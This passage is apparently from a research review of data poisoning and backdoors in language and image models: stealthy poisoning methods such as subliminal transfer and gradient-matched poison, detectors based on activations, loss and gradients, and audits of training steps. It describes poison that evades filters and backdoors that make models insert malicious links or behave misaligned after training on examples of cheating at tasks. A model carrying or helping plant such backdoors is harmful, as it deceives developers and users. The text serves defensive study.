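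The effect is fragile, though. It was weak when the LoRA add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also largely depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. When Nief and colleagues removed the prompt during testing, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model.

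Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer is a more robust version that uses ordinary requests. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer everyday questions concisely. They then removed every answer in which about 100 search patterns or a language-model rater found a trace of the target. The remaining answers were bland, such as "A software intermediary" in response to a request to explain what an API is. Yet GPT-4.1, trained on such answers from Google's much smaller Gemma 3, named Reagan in response to 80% of test questions about its favourites.

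Word-frequency filters and language-model raters caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, roughly the rate at which they flag harmless examples by mistake. Even a rater given the target and the method did no better. The researchers had already removed everything that a similar rater could detect, which makes this result less surprising. Paraphrasing all the answers had mixed results. With GPT-4.1 mini as the student, mentions of Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

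Phantom Transfer depends on the share of the dataset that is poisoned, unlike the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study, which depend on the number of poisoned examples. Most of the experiments used entirely poisoned datasets, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker therefore has to supply a large part of the fine-tuning set. A record of where the data came from could reveal that so much of it came from one supplier, even if the text looks innocent.

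Methods that look beyond the text are more promising. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients of subliminal data correlate with the direction they had used to steer the teacher. This might lead to a check that can be run before training. But *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds no validated screen that works on real models before training when the trait is unknown. After training, scanning for words whose probability had risen identified one class of traits with an AUC above 0.99. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes exaggerating the weight change from fine-tuning until the model brings up the hidden trait in unrelated conversations.

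Such tests need a comparison model fine-tuned on data from an unbiased teacher. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's animal preferences drift during fine-tuning even when the data carry no intended trait, and that the strongest initial preferences drift most.

### Winter Soldier

Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, also taught models something absent from the training data, but they used gradients instead of a teacher. Their aim was to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. Training on that pair would move a model's weights in a certain direction, so they searched for other sequences of tokens that would together move the weights in nearly the same direction. In symbols, they maximised

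cos(∇L(secret), Σ ∇L(poison))

where each ∇L is a gradient and the sum runs over the poisoned sequences. A model that trains on these sequences learns part of what it would have learned from the secret pair.

Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough. In one test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, every token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely choices at that point. A random token would have about a 0.04% chance of being among them. Fine-tuning on a billion clean tokens did not weaken the effect. As with Souly and colleagues' backdoors, the amount of poison seemed to matter more than its share of the data.

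A search of the corpus for the secret prompt or response would find nothing, but the poisoned sequences are gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise them and left designing stealthier poison to future work.

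## Finding poisoned examples in the model's activations

Screening by text fails when poisoned examples read like ordinary ones. But a model that has learned a backdoor responds differently to the trigger, and the difference may be visible in its activations. Several detectors therefore train a model on the suspect data, record each example's activations, and look for a group whose activations differ from the rest. The developer deletes that group and usually retrains the model from scratch. Unlike persona vectors, which also rely on activations, these detectors don't require the defender to choose a trait to look for.

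Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A common benchmark is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In a typical attack, someone adds a small mark to pictures of aeroplanes and labels them as birds. The trained model then classifies any marked aeroplane as a bird.

### Spectral signatures

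Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced one of the first methods of this kind. It treats each class separately:

1. Train a network on all the data and record the activations aᵢ of one late layer for every example in the class.
2. Subtract the class average, ā, from each.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred activations vary most, called the top singular vector.
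4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, ((aᵢ − ā) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

Suppose a class has ten examples with only two activations each. Eight clean examples lie around the origin at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Two poisoned examples both lie at (5, 5). The average is (1, 1), and the centred points vary most along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, so an example at (x, y) scores (x + y − 2)²/2. The poisoned examples score 32 each, and the clean ones score between 0 and 8. Tran and colleagues remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned ones they expect. If they expect at most two, they remove three examples, which are the two poisoned ones and the clean one at (−1, −1).

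Suppose two of the clean examples are very unusual birds, at (10, −10) and (−10, 10) instead of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average is still (1, 1), but the points now vary most along v = (1, −1)/√2, so the score becomes (x − y)²/2. The unusual birds score 200 each and the poisoned examples score 0. Deleting the three highest-scoring examples removes only clean ones.

The method works only if the poison causes more variation than any natural difference within the class. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned and clean activations are a distance d apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between them. Tran and colleagues prove that some threshold on the score misplaces less than a share ε of each group whenever

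d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The distance must be about 8σ if 10% of the class is poisoned, 24σ at 1% and 77σ at 0.1%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also catch poison that lies closer. Still, rarer poison generally has to stand out more.

In their main tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The attacks initially succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time. After one round of removal, their success rates fell to within a percentage point of a clean model's error rate. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, too few to keep the backdoor working. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because the signal was too weak until the network had learned to rely on the mark.

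Precision was low even in these favourable tests. The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so has to remove images from all ten. With 250 poisoned images, the defender deletes 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, so precision is at most 6.7%. Spectral scores are still used, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many parties train together without pooling their data.

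### Robust statistics in SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that a backdoor can work with too few poisoned examples for spectral signatures to detect. With a trigger of a single coloured pixel, the backdoor began to work at around 64 poisoned images, and with 125 the attack succeeded 63% of the time. Spectral signatures completely removed the backdoor when 512 or more images were poisoned. Between 64 and 256, the method deleted clean images instead, and the attack succeeded more often than with no defence.

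Their remedy, SPECTRE, addresses the problem of the two unusual birds by rescaling the activations so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. A large natural difference then no longer hides a smaller one caused by poison. The defender has to estimate how the clean examples vary using data that includes the poison, so Hayase and colleagues use robust estimators, which limit how far a small share of bad examples can distort the result. These estimators need many examples, but a class had only 5,000 images with 4,096 activations each, so SPECTRE first compresses the activations to fewer dimensions.

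SPECTRE also changes the score, giving weight to every direction with unusually high variance instead of only the top one. In a test with 500 poisoned images, scoring the whitened activations on the top direction alone left 118 of the poisoned images in the data, while the combined score left none. SPECTRE removed the single-pixel backdoor at every number of poisoned images tested. The defender still has to supply an estimate of the poison rate.

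### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for a separate cluster of activations instead of a direction. The network labels both a marked aeroplane and a real bird as "bird", but it relies on different features for each. The method takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to ten dimensions and splits each class into two clusters.

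The clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one is poisoned. The simplest check is cluster size. A small cluster is suspicious, although some clean classes also split 70 to 30. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well each example fits its own cluster compared with the other. The most reliable check was to retrain the model without one cluster and use it to classify the examples in that cluster. The retrained model still classifies most clean birds as birds, but it classifies marked aeroplanes as aeroplanes.

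The method found nearly all the poisoned examples among handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, with almost no false alarms. To poison the film reviews, Chen and colleagues added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster contained 479 reviews, and the signature was among its most characteristic words, so a person could easily have confirmed the poisoning. But these attacks were crude, and the poison made up 10% to 33% of the target class.

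### From classes to generated text

CUBE adapts clustering to text. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes how CUBE clusters all the training data by the model's internal representations and removes the outliers, which it treats as poison. The text models in such tests are often classifiers that, for instance, label reviews as positive or negative.

A model that generates text has no classes, and every request in a fine-tuning set can have a different answer, so there is no group of "birds" in which a marked aeroplane would stand out. The defender also cannot retrain the model without a cluster and then check that cluster's labels. Because the model computes new activations for every token, the defender must decide which ones represent an example.

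One option is to treat the whole dataset as a single class, but this makes the poison rarer and the clean examples more varied. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are about 5% of one class and 0.5% of the whole dataset. To meet Tran and colleagues' condition, the poison would then have to lie about three times as far from the clean examples, even if the clean examples were no more varied. Their method can tolerate some extra variety, since it still removed every poisoned image labeled as a pet when they merged cats and dogs into one class. But requests for recipes, legal advice and computer code differ much more than cats and dogs do, and those differences could easily produce the largest clusters and directions of variation.

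The evidence on generated text is limited and discouraging. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), which proposes a rival method, reports that on one question-answering dataset CUBE misclassified many clean examples and had a negative silhouette score, meaning that examples on average fitted the other cluster better than their own. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned Hindi text classifiers, notes that researchers developed activation methods mainly for convolutional networks, an older design for images, and that using these methods may require knowing the poison rate or the target class.

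### Tests on harder attacks

Even on images, the early results have not held up well. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 new experiments. About 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 58% had been tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence. In the new experiments, spectral signatures often kept the model accurate but left the backdoor working. On a dataset with 100 classes, attacks still succeeded 41% of the time on average at a poison rate of 0.5%, and 95% at a rate of 20%. More poison also makes a backdoor stronger, so the increase does not show that detection got worse. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some results.

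Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, identify a likely reason for such failures. Training adjusts a model's activations to fit its labels, including the false ones, so false labels are hard to detect from a poisoned model's activations. They studied an attack that switches 3% of the labels and leaves every image unchanged. For each image, they measured the share of its nearest neighbours, by activations, that had a different label. When the attacker wanted dogs with a trigger to be classified as cats, this test had an AUC of 0.546 on the poisoned model's activations, barely better than guessing. The AUC was 0.967 on activations from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels. It was 0.995 on the original network trained with correct labels, which shows that the false labels had caused the problem.

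Dey and Islam also counted how many clean images each method would delete while catching 90% of the false labels. Their own method compares an image's DINOv2 activations with the average for each class.

| Method | Trucks passing as deer | Dogs passing as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
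| Class averages on DINOv2 activations | 69 | 2,082 |

The older methods did badly partly because they had to delete images from every class. Given the attacked class, SPECTRE caught 83% of the false labels in the dog test but also deleted 1,739 clean images. Using activations from an outside model does not help every method. Within the attacked cat class, activation clustering had an AUC of 0.903 on the poisoned model but only 0.122 on DINOv2. The method ignores labels and looks for a cluster that the model creates as it learns the backdoor, and DINOv2 had not learned the backdoor.

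Catching most of the false labels did not always remove the backdoor. After the model was retrained on the filtered data, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks, but only from 94.7% to 24.3% for dogs. An existing label-checking method had a slightly higher AUC in the dog test but left the success rate at 67%. When the attacker chose labels to switch so as to evade the class-average method, that method found only 1.4% of the switched labels.

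### Starting from verified examples

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, also avoid the poisoned model's activations, and they assume that an investigator has already confirmed a few poisoned examples. In their main setup, the defender has 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, of which 20 are clean and two are poisoned. A separate network, trained on another dataset, measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. The score is a weighted share of poisoned examples among them:

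score = Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

Han and colleagues first tested attacks that use correctly labelled, slightly altered images to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 images, so roughly half or more of the images it removed were poisoned.

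Backdoors were harder to defend against. Four backdoor attacks that kept the correct labels succeeded 90% to 94% of the time without a defence, and SAGE reduced those rates to between 13% and 46%. Activation clustering reduced one attack's success rate to 4% but left the other three at about 89% or higher. SPECTRE reduced the same attack's rate to 12% and left the others between 56% and 90%.

The first two poisoned examples are hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this subtle kind. SAGE also relies on the other poisoned examples resembling the verified ones, and its designers have not tested it against an attacker who deliberately varies them. They tested it only on images and say other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation.

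### Can a detector tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no detector can work in general without assumptions about the attack or the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a training set and left the labels correct. The trained model tended to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. But a dataset could contain many cats in hats simply because people like to photograph them. If an attacker and a harmless photographer could produce the same dataset, an algorithm given only the data must return the same answer in both cases.

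Such features also arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could change a model's answer to "tennis ball" even though nobody had altered the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. Similarly, web pages contain rare strings followed by what looks like gibberish, such as a file header followed by encoded data, and a language model that learns this pattern has learned something much like Souly and colleagues' backdoor.

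The argument rules out a universal detector, but a detector can still work if its assumptions hold for the attacks a developer faces. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples have separable activations. An attacker who knows this can design poison whose activations resemble those of clean examples, which these methods may miss. A developer should therefore state the assumption and test whether it holds.

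Khaddaj and colleagues do this with a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output on examples with that feature when the training set gains one more such example. If g(k) is the average output after training on k of them, the strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor has a low g(0) and a high g(p), where p is the number of poisoned examples, so its strength must be large at some point between 0 and p. If a natural feature were stronger than the backdoor, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, so flagging it would be less of a mistake.

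They checked the assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10. In seven, the estimated strength of the backdoor distinguished poisoned from clean examples with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUC was 0.61 because there was so much poison that one more example made no difference. Training on smaller samples of the data raised the AUC to 0.99. In one setting with 1.5% poison, a model trained on the unfiltered data classified only 20% of triggered images correctly. Activation clustering and SPECTRE left that figure almost unchanged, spectral signatures raised it to 31%, and the new method raised it to 85%, the same as the model's accuracy on clean images. But each experiment required training 100,000 small image classifiers, which would be too expensive with large language models.

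## Watching loss and gradients while the model trains

Most activation-based detectors need a model that has already learned the poisoned data, but a developer can watch the loss and gradients from the first step of training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example, and the gradient determines how far and in which direction that example moves the model's weights. If poisoned examples stand out in either one, a developer could catch them before the model learns the backdoor.

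### Networks learn poisoned images faster

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tracked the loss separately on clean and poisoned images while training a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The average loss fell faster on the poisoned images for all nine attacks they tried, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs (full passes over the training data). Poisoned images are easier to learn because a mark that always comes with the label "bird" is a simpler clue than the many features a network needs to recognise a bird. The loss also fell fastest for the strongest attacks, so an attacker who wants a reliable backdoor will find this fast drop hard to avoid.

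Deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs did not work. Poisoned images have a low loss on average by then, but some still have a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the developer waits longer, many clean images reach a low loss too.

Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap artificially. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, their method replaces the loss ℓ with

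sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is a threshold of 0.5. An image with a loss above 0.5 trains as usual. Once its loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images end up hovering around the threshold, while poisoned images tend to fall through it because the network learns them so quickly. After epoch 20, the method sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss as a sample of the poison.

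For the remaining 80 epochs, the method trains the model normally on the other 99% of the data and in reverse on that sample, raising its loss to break the link between the mark and the label. Deleting the sample instead would leave at least nine tenths of the poisoned images in place. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, though the highest rate for any one attack was still 29.8%. Accuracy on clean images was about a point higher than with no defence. When the dataset contained no poison, the method lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

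The fixed 1% sample suits heavily poisoned datasets. On CIFAR-10 the sample contains 500 images, and nearly all of them can be poisoned if the dataset has 5,000 poisoned images. If an attacker planted only 50, at least 450 of the 500 would be clean, and the network would mostly unlearn good data.

### Why the signal weakens in pretraining

Li and colleagues could draw loss curves because their networks trained on every image up to 100 times. In pretraining, a model may train on a document only once. The developer then gets a single loss value for that document instead of a curve, and the software computes it before the model has learned anything from the document. Triggers can still work after a single pass, as they did when Godey and colleagues trained their models on each poisoned sample once.

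Comparing loss across documents might still reveal poisoning. If 250 documents contain the same trigger, the loss should be lower on the last ones than on the first. But the developer does not know which documents belong together, and by the time the loss on them has clearly dropped, the model has learned much of the backdoor. Low loss is also common in harmless text that many websites copy word for word, such as software licences and cookie notices.

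Loss should stay high on the gibberish passages that Souly and colleagues used to plant their backdoor, so a search for low loss would miss them. A model can learn to switch to random tokens after the trigger, but it can't learn which random token comes next.

A developer could rerun the whole corpus through a later checkpoint and look for documents whose loss had fallen unusually far. Computing the loss takes roughly a third of the compute of training on the same text, so each check would add about a third to the run's compute. Fine-tuning suits this method better because it often repeats the data. But the fine-tuning runs in the two gradient studies discussed below lasted only three epochs, while Li and colleagues used 20 to separate the poison.

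### Measuring how much of the input a network keeps

Loss is a single number per example and may miss changes inside the network. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers for 120 epochs and tracked two measures of mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Mutual information between the image and the network's last hidden layer indicates how much of the image the network retains. Mutual information between that layer and the network's predictions is a rough gauge of the network's certainty.

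The poisoned images followed unusual paths, but the paths depended on the attack. With BadNets, an attack that adds a visible patch, the network retained more information about poisoned images than about clean ones, apparently because it encoded both the patch and the original picture. With an attack that blended a faint second image over the whole picture, the retained information fell almost to zero by the end of training. A monitor that raised an alarm only at unusually high values would miss the blended attack.

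Liu and colleagues combined the deviations into a score, with lower values meaning that the poisoned class behaved more like the clean ones. BadNets, whose trigger is a visible patch, scored 0.28 at a poison rate of 10%. An attack whose trigger is practically invisible to people scored 0.55, so BadNets was harder to detect inside the network.

The researchers computed the score using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, so it is not a detection rate. A defender can measure only the class as a whole. The main experiments also made detection easier by using a lot of poison. For the BadNets attack, the researchers took 10% of the images from every class and relabelled them as one target class, so about half of that class was poisoned. When they took 1% instead, nearly a tenth of the target class was still poisoned, but by the end of training the network retained almost the same amount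 of information about that class as about clean classes.

The measurements also take a lot of computation, as Liu and colleagues trained a separate network to produce the estimates. They also had to add random noise to the classifier, because without it the first quantity depends only on the number of images. They leave language models, which have no clean classes to compare with, as an open question.

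### Gradients of single examples

A gradient test does not need repeated passes over the data, because a gradient can be computed for each example the first time the model processes it. Ordinary training software adds up the gradients in a batch without storing the individual ones, so a detector has to compute or recover them separately.

Researchers also use gradients to trace a known bad output back to the training examples that led to it. A developer screening new data usually has no such output, so they have to look for something odd in the gradients themselves.

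*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* proposes GraCeFul, which finds poisoned examples by clustering gradients. For each training example, GraCeFul computes the gradient for the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then uses a discrete cosine transform to separate the gradient's slow variations from its fast ones, keeps the slowest 1/64 of the result, and compresses that to 32 numbers. Finally, it uses these numbers to split the dataset into two clusters and deletes the smaller one.

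In tests on Llama-2-7B with a 10% poisoning rate, it found 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples on three question-answering datasets and 87% to 89% on a fourth, WebQA. The attack success rate fell to zero on all four. On WebQA, about 40 poisoned examples stayed in the training data and did no visible harm, which fits the finding that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

Like activation clustering, GraCeFul splits the data into two clusters even when none of it is poisoned. In later tests by a team that included two of its designers, it deleted 48% of a clean version of WebQA.

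### How GradSentry works

That later team, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, dropped the clustering and gave each example a score of its own. GradSentry also starts from the output-layer gradient, which for a single example is

G = Σ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

The sum runs over the tokens t that the model has to predict. The vector pₜ lists the probability the model assigned to each possible token, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else, and hₜ holds the final activations. Each token contributes its prediction error multiplied by the activations that produced the prediction.

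For Llama-2-7B, G has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. GradSentry keeps the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns. It then applies a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a singular value that gives its size. The example pushes the weights mainly in one direction if one value is much larger than the rest, and in many directions if many values are similar. To save time, GradSentry computes only the 16 largest values, σ₁ to σ₁₆.

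It then divides each value by their total, so that pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ, and computes the normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

H is 0 if a single value accounts for everything and 1 if all 16 are equal. Two made-up examples, each with values that add up to 100, show the range:

- **Concentrated:** one value of 85 and fifteen of 1. The sum −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ is 0.829, and dividing by log 16, which is 2.773, gives H = 0.30.
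- **Spread:** eight values of 10 and eight of 2.5. The sum is 2.580, so H = 0.93.

Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have higher entropy. To choose a threshold, GradSentry draws a smoothed histogram of all the scores, which should have one peak for clean examples and another, at higher scores, for poisoned ones. The threshold is the lowest point between the two peaks. If there is no clear second peak, GradSentry uses a fixed threshold of 0.7. On three of the four test datasets, the best threshold was about 0.75 to 0.76, so the concentrated example above would pass and the spread one would not.

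### How well it performed

The tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 training examples, and a poison rate of 10%. The text version of BadNets inserted rare letter strings into the question. Of the other three attacks, one inserted a fixed sentence, one placed trigger words in two parts of the prompt, and one rewrote the text in the style of the Bible. All four taught the model to end its answer by inviting the user to click on a malicious link.

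GradSentry detected every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate after training was zero. The table also gives F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

| Dataset | Recall | F1 across the four attacks | Examples flagged when none were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 69.7–73.4% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 0.06% |
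| NQ | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | 0.6% |

Recall stayed at 100% when Zhao and colleagues varied the poison rate from 1% to 90%. But high recall alone can be meaningless. When they computed the score from some middle layers of the network, recall was also 100%, but F1 was 18.18%, exactly what flagging every example in a dataset with 10% poison would produce. Scores from the output layer were the most reliable.

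Zhao and colleagues suggest that poison spreads the gradient out because a poisoned example has to preserve the normal task and also teach the link between trigger and response, which pulls the weights in more directions. A simpler explanation may be that poisoned answers are longer. G is a sum with one term per predicted token, so it cannot have more non-zero singular values than there are tokens. If the loss counts only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a two-token answer can score at most log 2 / log 16 = 0.25, and an eight-token answer at most 0.75. Many answers in these datasets are just a name or a date, and the poisoned ones have an extra phrase at the end.

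GradSentry may therefore be largely detecting long answers. The experiments cannot rule this out, because every attack appended the same phrase. Zhao and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade the detector, which padded the question with harmless sentences and kept 50% or 70% of the genuine answer before the malicious phrase. Recall was still 100%, but that would be expected under either explanation. If GradSentry is mostly detecting length, it should do much worse on data where normal answers run to several paragraphs. They also leave open how well it would work against an attacker who directly searches for low-entropy poison.

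### The cost of running it inside a training loop

GradSentry uses gradients, but it scores the whole dataset with the original model before the first weight update, so in practice it filters training data. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a data-centre GPU, which comes to between 7 and 17 minutes for a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar speed for a different gradient method that uses the last four blocks of a network. Processing 939,343 fine-tuning examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, or about 31 milliseconds of GPU time each. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per document, a billion documents would take one GPU 230 to 580 days, or a thousand GPUs 6 to 14 hours. Web documents are much longer than these question-and-answer examples, so the actual time would be longer.

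Zhao and colleagues timed only this separate pass. A developer could score examples during training by repeating the pass at every step, but this would add at least a third to the compute, for the same reason that rechecking the loss does. A more efficient version would reuse the prediction errors and final activations that each training step already computes. The added work would then be mainly the decomposition, but the developer would have to modify the training software to separate the examples in a batch. One full output-layer gradient for Llama-2-7B takes up about 260 megabytes at 16-bit precision, so a batch of 64 would need almost 17 gigabytes of memory unless the software shrank each gradient, scored it and discarded it immediately.

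The scores might also change during training. In the published tests, the model had not yet learned the backdoor, so its prediction errors on the malicious phrase were large. As the model learns the phrase, those errors shrink relative to the others and the entropy could fall. A monitor may therefore miss the poison unless it detects it early in training.

### From F1 to false alarms

F1 hides how many harmless examples a filter flags, but with perfect recall it is easy to work back. When R = 1, F1 equals 2P/(1 + P), so

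P = F1 / (2 − F1)

On WebQA with the BadNets attack, GradSentry's F1 was 71.5%, which gives a precision of 0.715/1.285, or about 56%. About 340 of the 3,401 training examples were poisoned, so GradSentry must have flagged about 611 examples, 271 of them harmless. That is a false positive rate of about 9% on the 3,061 harmless examples, close to the 10.6% it flagged on WebQA with no poison present.

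Losing 271 good examples may be acceptable for a fine-tuning set, since the model trained on the filtered data answered WebQA questions about as accurately as one trained on all the data.

A pretraining corpus would be very different. Nobody in these studies ran GradSentry on one, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that 250 of a billion documents are poisoned and that recall stays at 100%. At the WebQA false positive rate, the filter would flag about 89 million harmless documents, or roughly 350,000 for each poisoned one. At the 0.06% rate measured on clean FreebaseQA data, it would flag 600,000, or 2,400 for each poisoned one. A developer could spare 600,000 documents, but deleting 9% of the corpus would be a real loss.

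The real numbers could well be worse. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the histogram would have no visible second peak, so GradSentry would fall back on its threshold of 0.7. Web documents have hundreds of tokens or more, enough to make all 16 singular values substantial, so a large share of harmless documents might exceed that threshold. Zhao and colleagues say that using the method in pretraining needs further investigation.

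### Examples that are harmless alone

GradSentry scores each example by itself, which its designers present as an advantage. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that an example's effect can depend on the rest of the training data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

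Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone do not reveal what the German goes with. The name and the number task always appear together, and the model attributes the trait to the task, which does not come up in normal conversation. The clean lists show that the task doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that the name triggers as

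L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, L is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 once the 100,000 closely matching clean lists are included. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions, which makes q close to 0, removed the effect in the experiment too.

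Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with more worrying behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each under a system prompt stating that only passing the grading script mattered. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When cheating examples made up only 20% of a dataset of the same size, the figure was 15.7%.

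Clarke and colleagues did not test a gradient detector on this data. But GradSentry computes an example's entropy from only that example and the original model, so the 5,000 number lists would get the same scores with or without the clean lists that make them dangerous, though the threshold could change. Fine-tuning on a suspicious batch alone would also mislead a developer. Training on a mixture that resembles the final dataset would be a better test.

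### What developers have published

Godey and colleagues planted poison in their own pretraining run and published results on how often the triggers worked.

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance for developers from a non-profit software security foundation, recommends monitoring training for anomalies in the data, unexpected patterns in the loss, and behaviour that appears only with certain inputs. It also recommends recording a fingerprint of the approved weights and checking the weights against it before deployment. This would reveal later tampering but not a backdoor already in the approved weights. The guidance does not describe any company's practice.

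Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes experiments to help AI companies improve their defences. A red team tries to poison a model while a blue team tries to detect the attack, and the red team wins if the model escapes detection and then misbehaves in deployment. This contest would test a loss or gradient monitor against people who can change their poison after learning how the monitor works.

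## Checking training steps and testing checkpoints for backdoors

Loss and gradient monitors do not help if the person running them is the attacker. A dishonest engineer or outside contractor can show the developer one dataset and train on another. An auditor can catch this by repeating parts of the training. But if the agreed dataset is already poisoned, repeating the training only reproduces the backdoor, so someone has to test a checkpoint for it.

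### Repeating a training step

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose Proof-of-Training-Steps, a protocol for checking single weight updates while training is under way:

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same checkpoint.
2. The trainer runs one step and hands over the new weights, along with the batch of data, the settings and the random seeds that supposedly produced them.
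3. The auditor repeats the step on the declared batch but updates only the last layer, or the last few.
4. The auditor compares the two versions of those layers and accepts the step only if

‖W(auditor) − W(trainer)‖ < ε

The threshold ε comes from the differences between repeated honest runs.

When checking a single step, the auditor can freeze the earlier layers without distorting the comparison, because the last layer's update depends on the activations that reach it, and both parties compute these with the same starting weights. By the second step, the trainer's earlier layers have changed and the auditor's have not, so their results diverge even if the trainer is honest. Seddik and colleagues found that detection got worse when one check covered several steps.

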